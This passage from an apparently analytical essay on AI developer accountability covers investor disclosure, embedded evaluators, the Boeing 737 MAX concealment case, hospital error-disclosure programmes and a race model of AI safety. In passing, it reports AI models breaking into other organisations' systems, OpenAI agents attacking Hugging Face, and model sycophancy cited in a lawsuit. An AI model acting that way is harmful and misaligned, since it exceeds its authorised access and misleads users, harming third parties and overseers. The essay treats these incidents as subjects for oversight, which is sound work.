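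A risk warning can also mislead if it says something "could" happen when it already has, and American courts have let investors sue companies over such warnings. Anthropic warns that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Its models had already done so when it filed, though Anthropic had announced those break-ins in July.

Still, a developer could keep many safety compromises from its investors without breaking the law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud; a company must have said something that the silence makes misleading. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, a lost week of testing may not be material. Courts also usually dismiss claims based on vague, optimistic promises, reasoning that reasonable investors do not rely on them, and Amodei's vow not to bend to pressure might well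 count as such a promise.

The rules even discourage some explanations. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment because of the "quiet period", during which a company selling shares has to limit its public statements.

### Why investors cannot stand in for the public

Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. A hypothetical example shows how far shareholders' interests can diverge from those of outsiders. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn shareholders $5 billion, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would destroy the $1.5 trillion company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else.

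The expected loss to shareholders is $1.5 billion, so the release leaves them $3.5 billion better off on average. The expected loss to everyone else is $10 billion. A fully informed investor who cared only about these shares would vote for the release. Insurance would not close the gap between these losses, because Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe on this scale.

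Large pension and index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in thousands of companies, and a disaster that ruined much of the economy would cost them far more than one developer could earn for them, so they have a financial reason to want every developer to be cautious. At Anthropic, though, their votes could not decide the matter, so they would have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

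Anyone can read what a company discloses to investors in a prospectus, which is one benefit to the public. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic's admission about capability outpacing safety was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". A legislator can quote the prospectus, and a plaintiff can use it to show that the company foresaw a danger.

### Embedded evaluators, industry standards and the White House accord

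On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Moran quotes. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

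Embedded evaluators could fix a weakness of earlier outside testing. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, whereas someone who works at the company for months could see it cut back a test plan as a rival's launch approached. Federal bank examiners also work inside the largest American banks, but the law entitles them to see the bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop a dangerous practice. An invited evaluator has neither power. At a minimum, the developer should not be able to dismiss evaluators for an unwelcome finding, and they should be free to report it to a regulator.

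Coordination addresses the problem in the two-company example, where both companies would earn more if both waited. An industry standards body could set minimum test periods for everyone, so that no developer lost customers by being careful. The body would need legal protection, because competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law. It might also write rules that favor its largest members. The Los Angeles Times described the regulation that the big AI companies have proposed as "tantamount to self-regulation".

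The brokerage industry has a workable compromise in FINRA, a private body that brokers pay for. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI standards body with a public supervisor could enforce a delay that no developer would choose alone. Without one, it would offer only peer accountability, which is weak among companies competing for the same customers.

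The White House accord is weaker than either because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. An external auditor could still be useful if it published its findings and the company could not easily replace it. The accord may also gain some legal force indirectly, since a company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

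## The Boeing 737 MAX: company penalties and individual blame

American aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new model, while AI developers can largely decide for themselves when a new model is ready. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Court filings, a congressional investigation and Boeing's own admissions now document nearly everything that happened, from a rival's product to the penalties, more fully than any AI case has been documented.

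### How the A320neo led to a training target

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In mid-2011, as American Airlines prepared to order 260 Airbus jets, Boeing chose instead to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that it had designed the MAX as a "competitive answer" to its rival's aircraft. House investigators also found that the A320neo put Boeing under pressure to cut costs, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

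An old design had a great commercial advantage because pilots already knew how to fly it. The FAA rates the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Level B takes a few hours on a tablet or computer. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars. It also keeps pilots away from flights that earn money. If the MAX required only Level B training, an airline that flew the older 737 could save a lot by choosing it over the Airbus.

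Boeing therefore made it a design objective that the FAA require no more than Level B training. It also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2014 one of Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA on training, wrote that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise Level B. Another expected that, if Boeing lost Level B, colleagues would say he had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

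### What Boeing kept from the FAA

The larger engines made the nose pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, which is a tight corkscrew. Airline pilots would not normally fly this maneuver, but the FAA considers it in certification. To correct the pitch-up, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS could operate only at about 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20 percent, which included take-off and landing speeds. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

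Two FAA groups needed to know about the change, but Boeing told only the one that judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the training level. Boeing had told that group in June 2015 that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, and the group provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

Three months later, MCAS activated at low speed while Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX was flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them. Boeing admitted in the 2021 settlement that the two men then deliberately kept the change from the training group. Within days the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's draft report, arguing that the system operated outside normal flight. A Boeing employee repeated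 the request in January 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's criminal charge (2021). Airlines' manuals had to include relevant information from that report, so the deletion helped keep pilots from learning that MCAS existed.

### The crashes of October 2018 and March 2019

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a near miss the day before the first crash. A faulty sensor on a Lion Air jet triggered MCAS, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

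On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

### What Boeing and its people paid

| Proceeding | Amount | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal settlement, January 2021 | $2.51 billion: a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for families | Boeing | Prosecutors deferred the case for three years |
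| Trial of Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, March 2022 | None | – | The jury acquitted him |
| Shareholders' suit against directors, 2022 | $237.5 million | The directors' insurers | Settled without an admission of wrongdoing |
| SEC penalties, September 2022 | $200 million and $1 million | Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg | Both settled without admitting or denying the findings |
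| Second criminal settlement, May 2025 | About $1.1 billion | Boeing | A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

Prosecutors set the 2021 fine at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. Federal sentencing guidelines allowed a fine twice as large. A fine equal to the gain is too small to deter a company that might escape it.

Boeing's other losses were much larger. About 70 percent of the 2021 settlement went to airlines for the grounding, although Boeing could count earlier payments to them toward that amount. The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each over 2019 Ethiopian Airlines* puts the total cost of the accidents to Boeing at more than $20 billion, about 82 times the savings on training. Boeing therefore lost far more through its customers and the grounding than through prosecution, but only after 346 people had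 died.

Individuals faced very little punishment. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that his message about lying referred to a malfunctioning simulator. The jury acquitted him in under two hours. Boeing made its admission about its pilots in its own agreement with prosecutors. Forkner was not a party to that agreement, so the admission proves nothing against him.

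Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pension and stock. The SEC found that after the first crash he had assured the public that the MAX was safe, although he knew Boeing was redesigning MCAS to fix a safety problem. His $1 million penalty, less than 2 percent of what he left with, was for misleading investors. No executive has paid a penalty for how Boeing designed the aircraft or dealt with the FAA.

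Families have won larger sums from juries. *Decizie istorică în instanță*, a Romanian news report, lists awards of $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026 over deaths on the Ethiopian flight. A third jury awarded a United Nations engineer's family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. But most families settled privately, and only two of the Ethiopian cases were still pending in American courts after the third verdict.

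### The criminal case from 2024 to 2026

The 2021 settlement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the settlement. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate programme against fraud.

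Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of its process for choosing the monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors offered Boeing better terms that did not require a guilty plea. The company still had to pay the fine and meet the compliance spending requirement, and it had to provide another $444.5 million for the victims' families. It could also choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

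Prosecutors defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He called the families' objections compelling but said he could not block a dismissal just because he disagreed about the public interest, according to Yamat in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to revive the criminal case against Boeing (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It held that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether dismissing the charge was wise. The court refused a rehearing in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the agreement.

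The families had little influence at the start. In February 2020 officials told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and later apologised for what they called a miscommunication. A judge ruled in 2023 that prosecutors had violated the families' right to be consulted about the first settlement. By 2025 the families disagreed about the final deal. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, said there would be no meaningful accountability without a trial.

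### Who was to blame inside Boeing

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected the common responses of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group. The person in charge may have had no part in the decision, and blaming everyone obscures who contributed most. He wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, though ignorance is a poor excuse for people who should have known.

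At Boeing, many people contributed and most had something to say in their defence:

- Managers made Level B a fixed target, but prosecutors did not find that they had told anyone to mislead the FAA.
- Engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, and Boeing reported this to the FAA's airworthiness group.
- The chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.
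- The technical pilots learned of the change late and, by Boeing's account, concealed it.
- The FAA's two groups had separate staff and reporting lines, and the group that knew did not tell the other.

Official accounts disagree about who deserves most of the blame. In the 2021 settlement, the US Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. House investigators blamed management for a lack of transparency, engineers for faulty assumptions and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Democratic staff wrote the House report, which Republicans on the committee called partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

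On Thompson's test, the managers who set the training target share the blame even if they never heard about the simulator flight. They made it expensive for Boeing to tell the FAA about changes to MCAS, and they left that job to two pilots who knew how much the company wanted Level B. A manager should foresee that staff in that position may keep quiet.

### Can a company itself be to blame?

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a company can be morally responsible in its own right. It must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand what is at stake, and have control over what it does. He illustrates how a group's judgement can differ from its members' with workers who jointly own a company. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, and each thinks it worth buying only if the answer to all three questions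 is yes:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the cost bearable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Worker B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Worker C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for buying the device, yet everyone votes against it. To be consistent, the company must either buy a device that no worker thinks worth buying or reject one of the majority's views. Its judgement is therefore not simply the sum of its members' judgements. Pettit adds that if only individuals could be blamed, people could organise themselves so that their company did harm for which nobody was fully responsible.

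Boeing meets Pettit's conditions. Its engineers understood MCAS, and the company could have told the FAA's training group about the change. But prosecutors relied on a simpler legal rule, under which a company is liable for crimes that employees commit at work and partly for its benefit. The case against Boeing therefore depended on what two pilots had done. A jury acquitted one and prosecutors never charged the other, so the company paid penalties for a conspiracy of which no individual has been convicted. Pettit's theory would support a charge that fits better, against the organisation itself for letting one part of the FAA know what another part did not.

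Critics of corporate blame object that it shelters individuals. Shareholders bear the fine, including many who bought their shares after the misconduct, while the executives who set the targets can keep their pay. A settlement also lets prosecutors secure a large penalty without a risky trial of anyone senior. Pettit does not intend corporate blame to shelter individuals, since he holds that people remain responsible for their own part in what a company does. The Boeing case suggests that the law needs a separate way to hold them accountable.

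### Four ways to reach individuals

American courts can convict executives of food and drug violations they did not know about. Under the responsible-officer doctrine, prosecutors have to show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though an executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined only $250, but later penalties were heavier. Three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, agreed to pay $34.5 million in 2007, and two executives of an egg producer received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. A similar rule for aircraft would have let prosecutors charge a senior Boeing manager without proving that he knew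 what the technical pilots were doing. The drawback is that a manager can be convicted under such a rule even if he was simply too far removed from the work to notice the violation.

Britain's senior managers regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Since 2016 regulators have had to approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Fines have been rare. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The bank had paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. Fines may be rare because managers have become more careful or because regulators seldom use the power, and the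 number of fines alone is not enough to tell which.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. Knowingly certifying false accounts can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if done wilfully. But the signature does not prove that the executive knew the accounts were false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the provision, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud.

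Company directors can also be liable for failing to oversee safety. In Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no attempt to set up a system for reporting a central risk. Such claims usually fail, but in 2021 a judge allowed one against Boeing's directors to proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The case settled for $237.5 million. The directors paid none of this themselves, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the bereaved families because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

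The British model would suit AI developers best. OpenAI attributed the decision to release GPT-6 Astra to its "leadership", so outsiders cannot tell who made it. Under a senior managers regime, one named person would answer for testing, another for containing models during tests, and a third for the release. Requiring a signed certificate that the required tests were done would strengthen the regime, since the signatory could not easily claim later to have been unaware of a shortened schedule. The directors' duty adds less, because a board with a safety committee, such as OpenAI's, is harder to sue even if the committee never objects to anything.

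### Does personal blame make staff hide mistakes?

Safety specialists often object that punishing individuals makes others afraid to report mistakes that could end their careers. The organisation then cannot correct those mistakes. For this reason, aviation has long protected staff who report errors.

Boeing's records lend the objection some support. The technical pilot feared that if he told the FAA too much, colleagues would blame him for a loss of tens of millions of dollars, which he wrote would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees already faced personal blame, which encouraged them to stay silent.

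But the objection applies mainly to junior staff and honest mistakes. A rule that punishes concealment gives people a reason to disclose problems, and a rule aimed at senior managers gives them a reason to want bad news early. The organisation must also make it safe for staff to raise problems. After the crashes, Boeing had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business unit managers. An AI developer could likewise separate its safety testers from the managers responsible for the launch date.

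### Competition as an excuse

Competitive pressure excuses a decision only if it leaves no reasonable alternative. Boeing could reasonably have told the training group about MCAS and accepted simulator training if the FAA required it. By its own estimate, this would have cost $243.6 million, about a quarter of one percent of its 2016 revenue. The estimate may not include orders lost to Airbus, but losing orders is an ordinary business risk. Boeing also cannot defend itself by arguing that "someone else will", since Airbus would not have concealed MCAS in its place.

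In his paper on insurance, Trout lists competition among the forces that distort how much care companies take. Ideally, a company would add precautions until the next one cost more than it was worth to society, but the advantage of being first to market can make it stop earlier. This explains why ordinary managers make reckless decisions and is a good argument for regulation, but it does not excuse those decisions.

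Pressure can still reduce the blame some people deserve. A technical pilot under orders not to create any training differences has less freedom than the executive who gave the orders. If he conceals a danger, he is still at fault, but less than if he had set the target himself.

Competition increases the blame on the people who set the target. They chose to expose others to a risk for money, and the law already treats a larger gain as an aggravating factor. In the 2021 settlement, 26 of the 34 points that measured the seriousness of Boeing's offence came from a gain of more than $150 million. Leaders who know that a race tempts staff to cut corners also have a stronger duty to guard against it. AI executives can hardly claim that they didn't foresee the risk, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

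### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers have no established certification standard like the one aircraft makers work to, and this affects what counts as a crime. Prosecutors charged Boeing with obstructing a specific government decision, the FAA's choice of a training level. No American agency has to make a comparable decision before a developer releases a frontier model. A developer that concealed a shortened test might commit no similar offence, unless it misled investors, customers or a state such as California that requires truthful reports.

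Certification alone is not enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the rules, and concluded that the rules needed fixing. A standard for AI would be even harder to write, because a new model may have abilities that nobody knew to test for.

Harm from an aircraft is also much easier to trace than harm from AI. Investigators knew within hours which aircraft had crashed and who was on board, and flight recorders showed what MCAS had done. In October 2022 a judge found that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the victims' families, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He had to follow a fairly short chain, from the concealment to the lighter training to pilots who did not know how to respond. After a cyberattack on a hospital, investigators may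 never learn whether the attacker used AI, let alone which developer's model or which shortened test was to blame.

AI developers can still keep detailed records, as OpenAI did of its agents' messages in the Hugging Face case. But METR needed OpenAI's consent to examine them, whereas public investigators can legally seize a crashed aircraft's flight recorders.

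## Admitting errors in hospitals, and the case for disclosing AI safety compromises

Boeing concealed a change to its aircraft and lost far more than it had hoped to save. Several hospitals have tried the opposite policy, admitting their mistakes, and researchers have tracked the legal claims against them. American doctors had long heard that admitting a mistake would invite a lawsuit.

### Michigan's offer to injured patients

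Until 2001 the University of Michigan Health System typically gave each malpractice claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee later advised whether to settle or go to trial. In July 2001 it began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, describe how the programme worked once it was fully running in February 2003:

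1. An employee, patient, relative or lawyer reports an injury.
2. Risk managers with clinical experience investigate, and talk to the patient as they learn more.
3. If they find an error, the hospital admits it and offers compensation. If they find none, the hospital explains why and defends the claim if necessary.
4. The hospital uses the findings to improve its care.

The researchers compared claims from 1995 to 2001, before the programme began, with later claims up to September 2007. In the table, claims and lawsuits are monthly averages per 100,000 hospital discharges and outpatient visits.

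| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Claims that did not become lawsuits | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% (could be chance) |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 | −40% |

The study had no control group, so it cannot prove that the programme caused these changes. Claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, and a 1994 state law had capped some damages and made patients give six months' notice before suing. Kachalia and colleagues partly addressed this by noting that the hospital's actuaries had forecast a roughly stable rate of claims, while the actual rate was more than 25 percent lower. But the forecast was the hospital's own, and Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study,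 led the programme.

The study could not show why paid claims fell. Patients may have wanted an honest explanation more than money, the hospital may have injured fewer people, or it may have paid fewer of the people it injured.

### Later studies of more hospitals

Erlanger Health System in Tennessee began a similar programme in 2009. Legal claims fell by 66 percent and defence costs by 51 percent, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

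A Massachusetts study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), had a stronger design and more modest results. It compared four hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that did not, so a statewide decline in claims would appear in both groups and not be mistaken for an effect of the programme. Trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

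Even this result is disputed. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (2023), Florence LeCraw, who had led the Erlanger study, and co-authors Montanera and Mroz alleged three serious statistical flaws. Four members of the Massachusetts team, including Yitshak-Sade and Kachalia, replied that the critics' own method produced inaccurate results (*Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, 2023). According to the critics' *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the team also said it had not intended a causal analysis. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the team's data agreement does not let them check the team's results.

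Massachusetts hospitals reviewed 989 adverse events between 2013 and 2015, and only 5 percent led to malpractice claims or lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that 91 percent of the events did not qualify for compensation, and that the median payment for those that did was $75,000. The hospitals therefore discussed about 900 events for which they offered no money, and few of those patients sued. However, the hospitals themselves decided which events qualified.

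None of these studies assigned hospitals to a programme at random, so hospitals with good safety records or confident managers may have been more willing to volunteer, and might have done well without a programme. The studies also measured legal claims much better than safety. At Michigan, incidents reported to risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Staff had probably become more willing to report problems, but the increase does not show that patients suffered fewer injuries. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) cites a 2026 review that found only limited evidence that such programmes affect patients, staff or safety.

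### Apologies without an offer

Thirty-nine US states have tried a cheaper approach by passing apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. The hope is that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. In *Sorry Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi tested this with eight years of insurance claims data covering 90 percent of the American doctors in one specialty.

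The apology laws had no substantial effect for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, claims were 46 percent more likely to become lawsuits, according to Advisory Board (2019), and average payments rose. The researchers' explanation is that surgical patients are more likely to already know the risks, while other patients may learn from the apology that somebody made a mistake. Those patients can then sue over the mistake even though the apology is inadmissible.

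*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study by Ho and Liu with a more favourable result, which was that payments were 13 percent lower in states with apology laws. But Ho and Liu used a national database that contains only cases in which a doctor paid, so they could not tell whether the laws led more patients to sue.

The studies suggest that admitting a mistake is risky if the hospital does nothing else for the patient, and much less risky if it also investigates, explains what happened and makes a fair offer. This is an inference from separate studies, since no experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

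### Legal exposure, with and without a victim

The hospital evidence applies best to AI incidents with known victims. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could do what Michigan did: tell the victim what had happened, investigate and offer to pay for the damage. When a developer shortens a safety test, however, there may be no victim yet to compensate. Its admission would then resemble an apology without compensation, which mainly helps future plaintiffs find evidence. The Raines, for example, quoted OpenAI's admission about sycophancy in their lawsuit.

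A company's lawyers will therefore advise silence, but silence also has legal risks. If somebody is later harmed, discovery may reveal that the company knew about the gap and hid it, which makes punitive damages more likely.

The law could also reduce the legal risk of admitting a compromise. American courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Legislators could give prompt disclosures the same protection and still let plaintiffs prove the underlying facts with other evidence. The record of apology laws suggests that this would not be enough alone, so the protection should depend on the developer finishing the missing tests and compensating anyone the fault has harmed.

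### What users and regulators gain

A disclosure is most useful to people who can act on it. If a hospital learns that a new model was tested for only two weeks, it can keep the old one for another month. An insurer can raise its premiums, and a regulator can ask when the developer will finish the tests. Most individual users will do nothing, and some will not understand the disclosure, but they benefit if hospitals and regulators act.

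One objection to disclosure is that a list of skipped tests also shows attackers where to probe. This is a good reason to delay publishing some details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. A developer could similarly tell the public at once that it had not finished its cyber tests, but give the details only to a regulator until the tests were finished.

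Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for not disclosing safety compromises. A competitor learns little of value from the length of a test, the name of the executive who approved the release or the date of a repair. The tests themselves may be valuable, but California's SB 53 already lets a company redact trade secrets from its reports.

A more serious worry is that companies will treat disclosure as permission to proceed. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated even more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI developer could likewise feel freer to cut tests once it had a form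 for admitting the cuts. A disclosure should therefore commit the developer to fixing the problem by a set date that a regulator can enforce.

### Penalties that still leave a reason to confess

Disclosure can deter compromises, because a manager may refuse to cut a test if the reason will be published under their name. But if only the companies that disclose compromises are punished for them, companies will learn to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long system cards, so critics have far more to quote from them than from a developer that publishes nothing.

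The earlier example of two competing companies, in which each gained $10 million by releasing early, shows how a regulator could avoid this. If the fine for concealment is $100 million and the chance of discovery is one in twenty, concealment costs a company only $5 million on average. A company will confess only if the fine for a disclosed compromise is below $5 million, but that fine must exceed $10 million to deter the compromise, so no fine can do both.

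If the chance of discovery were one in four, concealment would cost a company $25 million on average. A fine between $10 million and $25 million for a disclosed compromise would then make early release unprofitable but still leave the company better off disclosing than concealing. Leniency towards companies that disclose therefore works only if those that conceal have a real chance of being caught.

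Aviation has a similar bargain for individuals. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the waiver does not cover deliberate violations. A safety compromise is deliberate, so a developer who admits one should expect a lower penalty rather than immunity.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Disclosures also reach competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued that this kind of openness can increase the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.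 Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but one in ten of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win would fall to about 49 percent.

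Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose full safety, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.7. The leader can rule this out only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, because its rival cannot go below zero. The leader then wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps between the teams, the chance of disaster is about 42 percent, compared with zero when they knew nothing.

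In this model, the dangerous information is how close the race is, whereas a developer's admission that it shortened its tests mainly reveals how careful it was. The model cannot show what happens when a team misjudges its rival's caution, because in equilibrium each team correctly anticipates the other's behavior. Real developers can easily make this mistake, since they seldom see each other's test schedules.

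Mistaken beliefs can cause a race that neither company wants. In the original two-company example, beliefs made no difference because releasing early paid more whatever the other company did. But suppose customers dislike a rushed release, so a company that releases early while the other waits earns $45 million instead of $60 million. As before, the company that waits in that case earns nothing, and each company earns $50 million if both wait and $10 million if both release early. Each company will then wait if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will wait too. A company that puts the chance at 60 percent will release early, but it would wait if reliable disclosures persuaded it that the chance was 90 percent.

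The same disclosures would do harm if they revealed that a competitor cut corners more often than anyone had thought, so openness about safety eases competitive pressure only if developers are more careful than their rivals fear. It works best when companies report completed tests as well as skipped ones and an independent party checks both.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning still applies to some of what a developer might disclose. A developer that explains before a launch that it is cutting tests because its model is two weeks behind a competitor's reveals how close the race is. Developers should instead tell a regulator in advance but wait until release day to tell the public, and leave out how well their unreleased models perform.

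### Four recipients

| Recipient | What it should receive | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A short notice on release day | Avoid the product, complain, press legislators | Cannot check the notice or demand more |
| **Regulator** | The full account, before release if possible | Demand records, set a deadline, impose a penalty | May lack experts, and can fail to act without anyone noticing |
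| **Other developers** | The technical lesson, but no launch dates | Run the same test on their own models | May use the information to compete |
| **Independent evaluators** | The model, the test plan and the results so far | Run the missing tests | Need the developer's consent unless the law gives them access |

Only the regulator fully meets Bovens's definition of a forum, because only it can compel answers and impose a penalty. The public notice is still necessary because it lets outsiders see whether the regulator has acted. Other developers have the most to learn from disclosure. If one company finds that its shortened tests missed a fault in long conversations, its competitors can check their own models for it before anyone is hurt. But sharing launch dates could help developers coordinate against customers and might break antitrust law.

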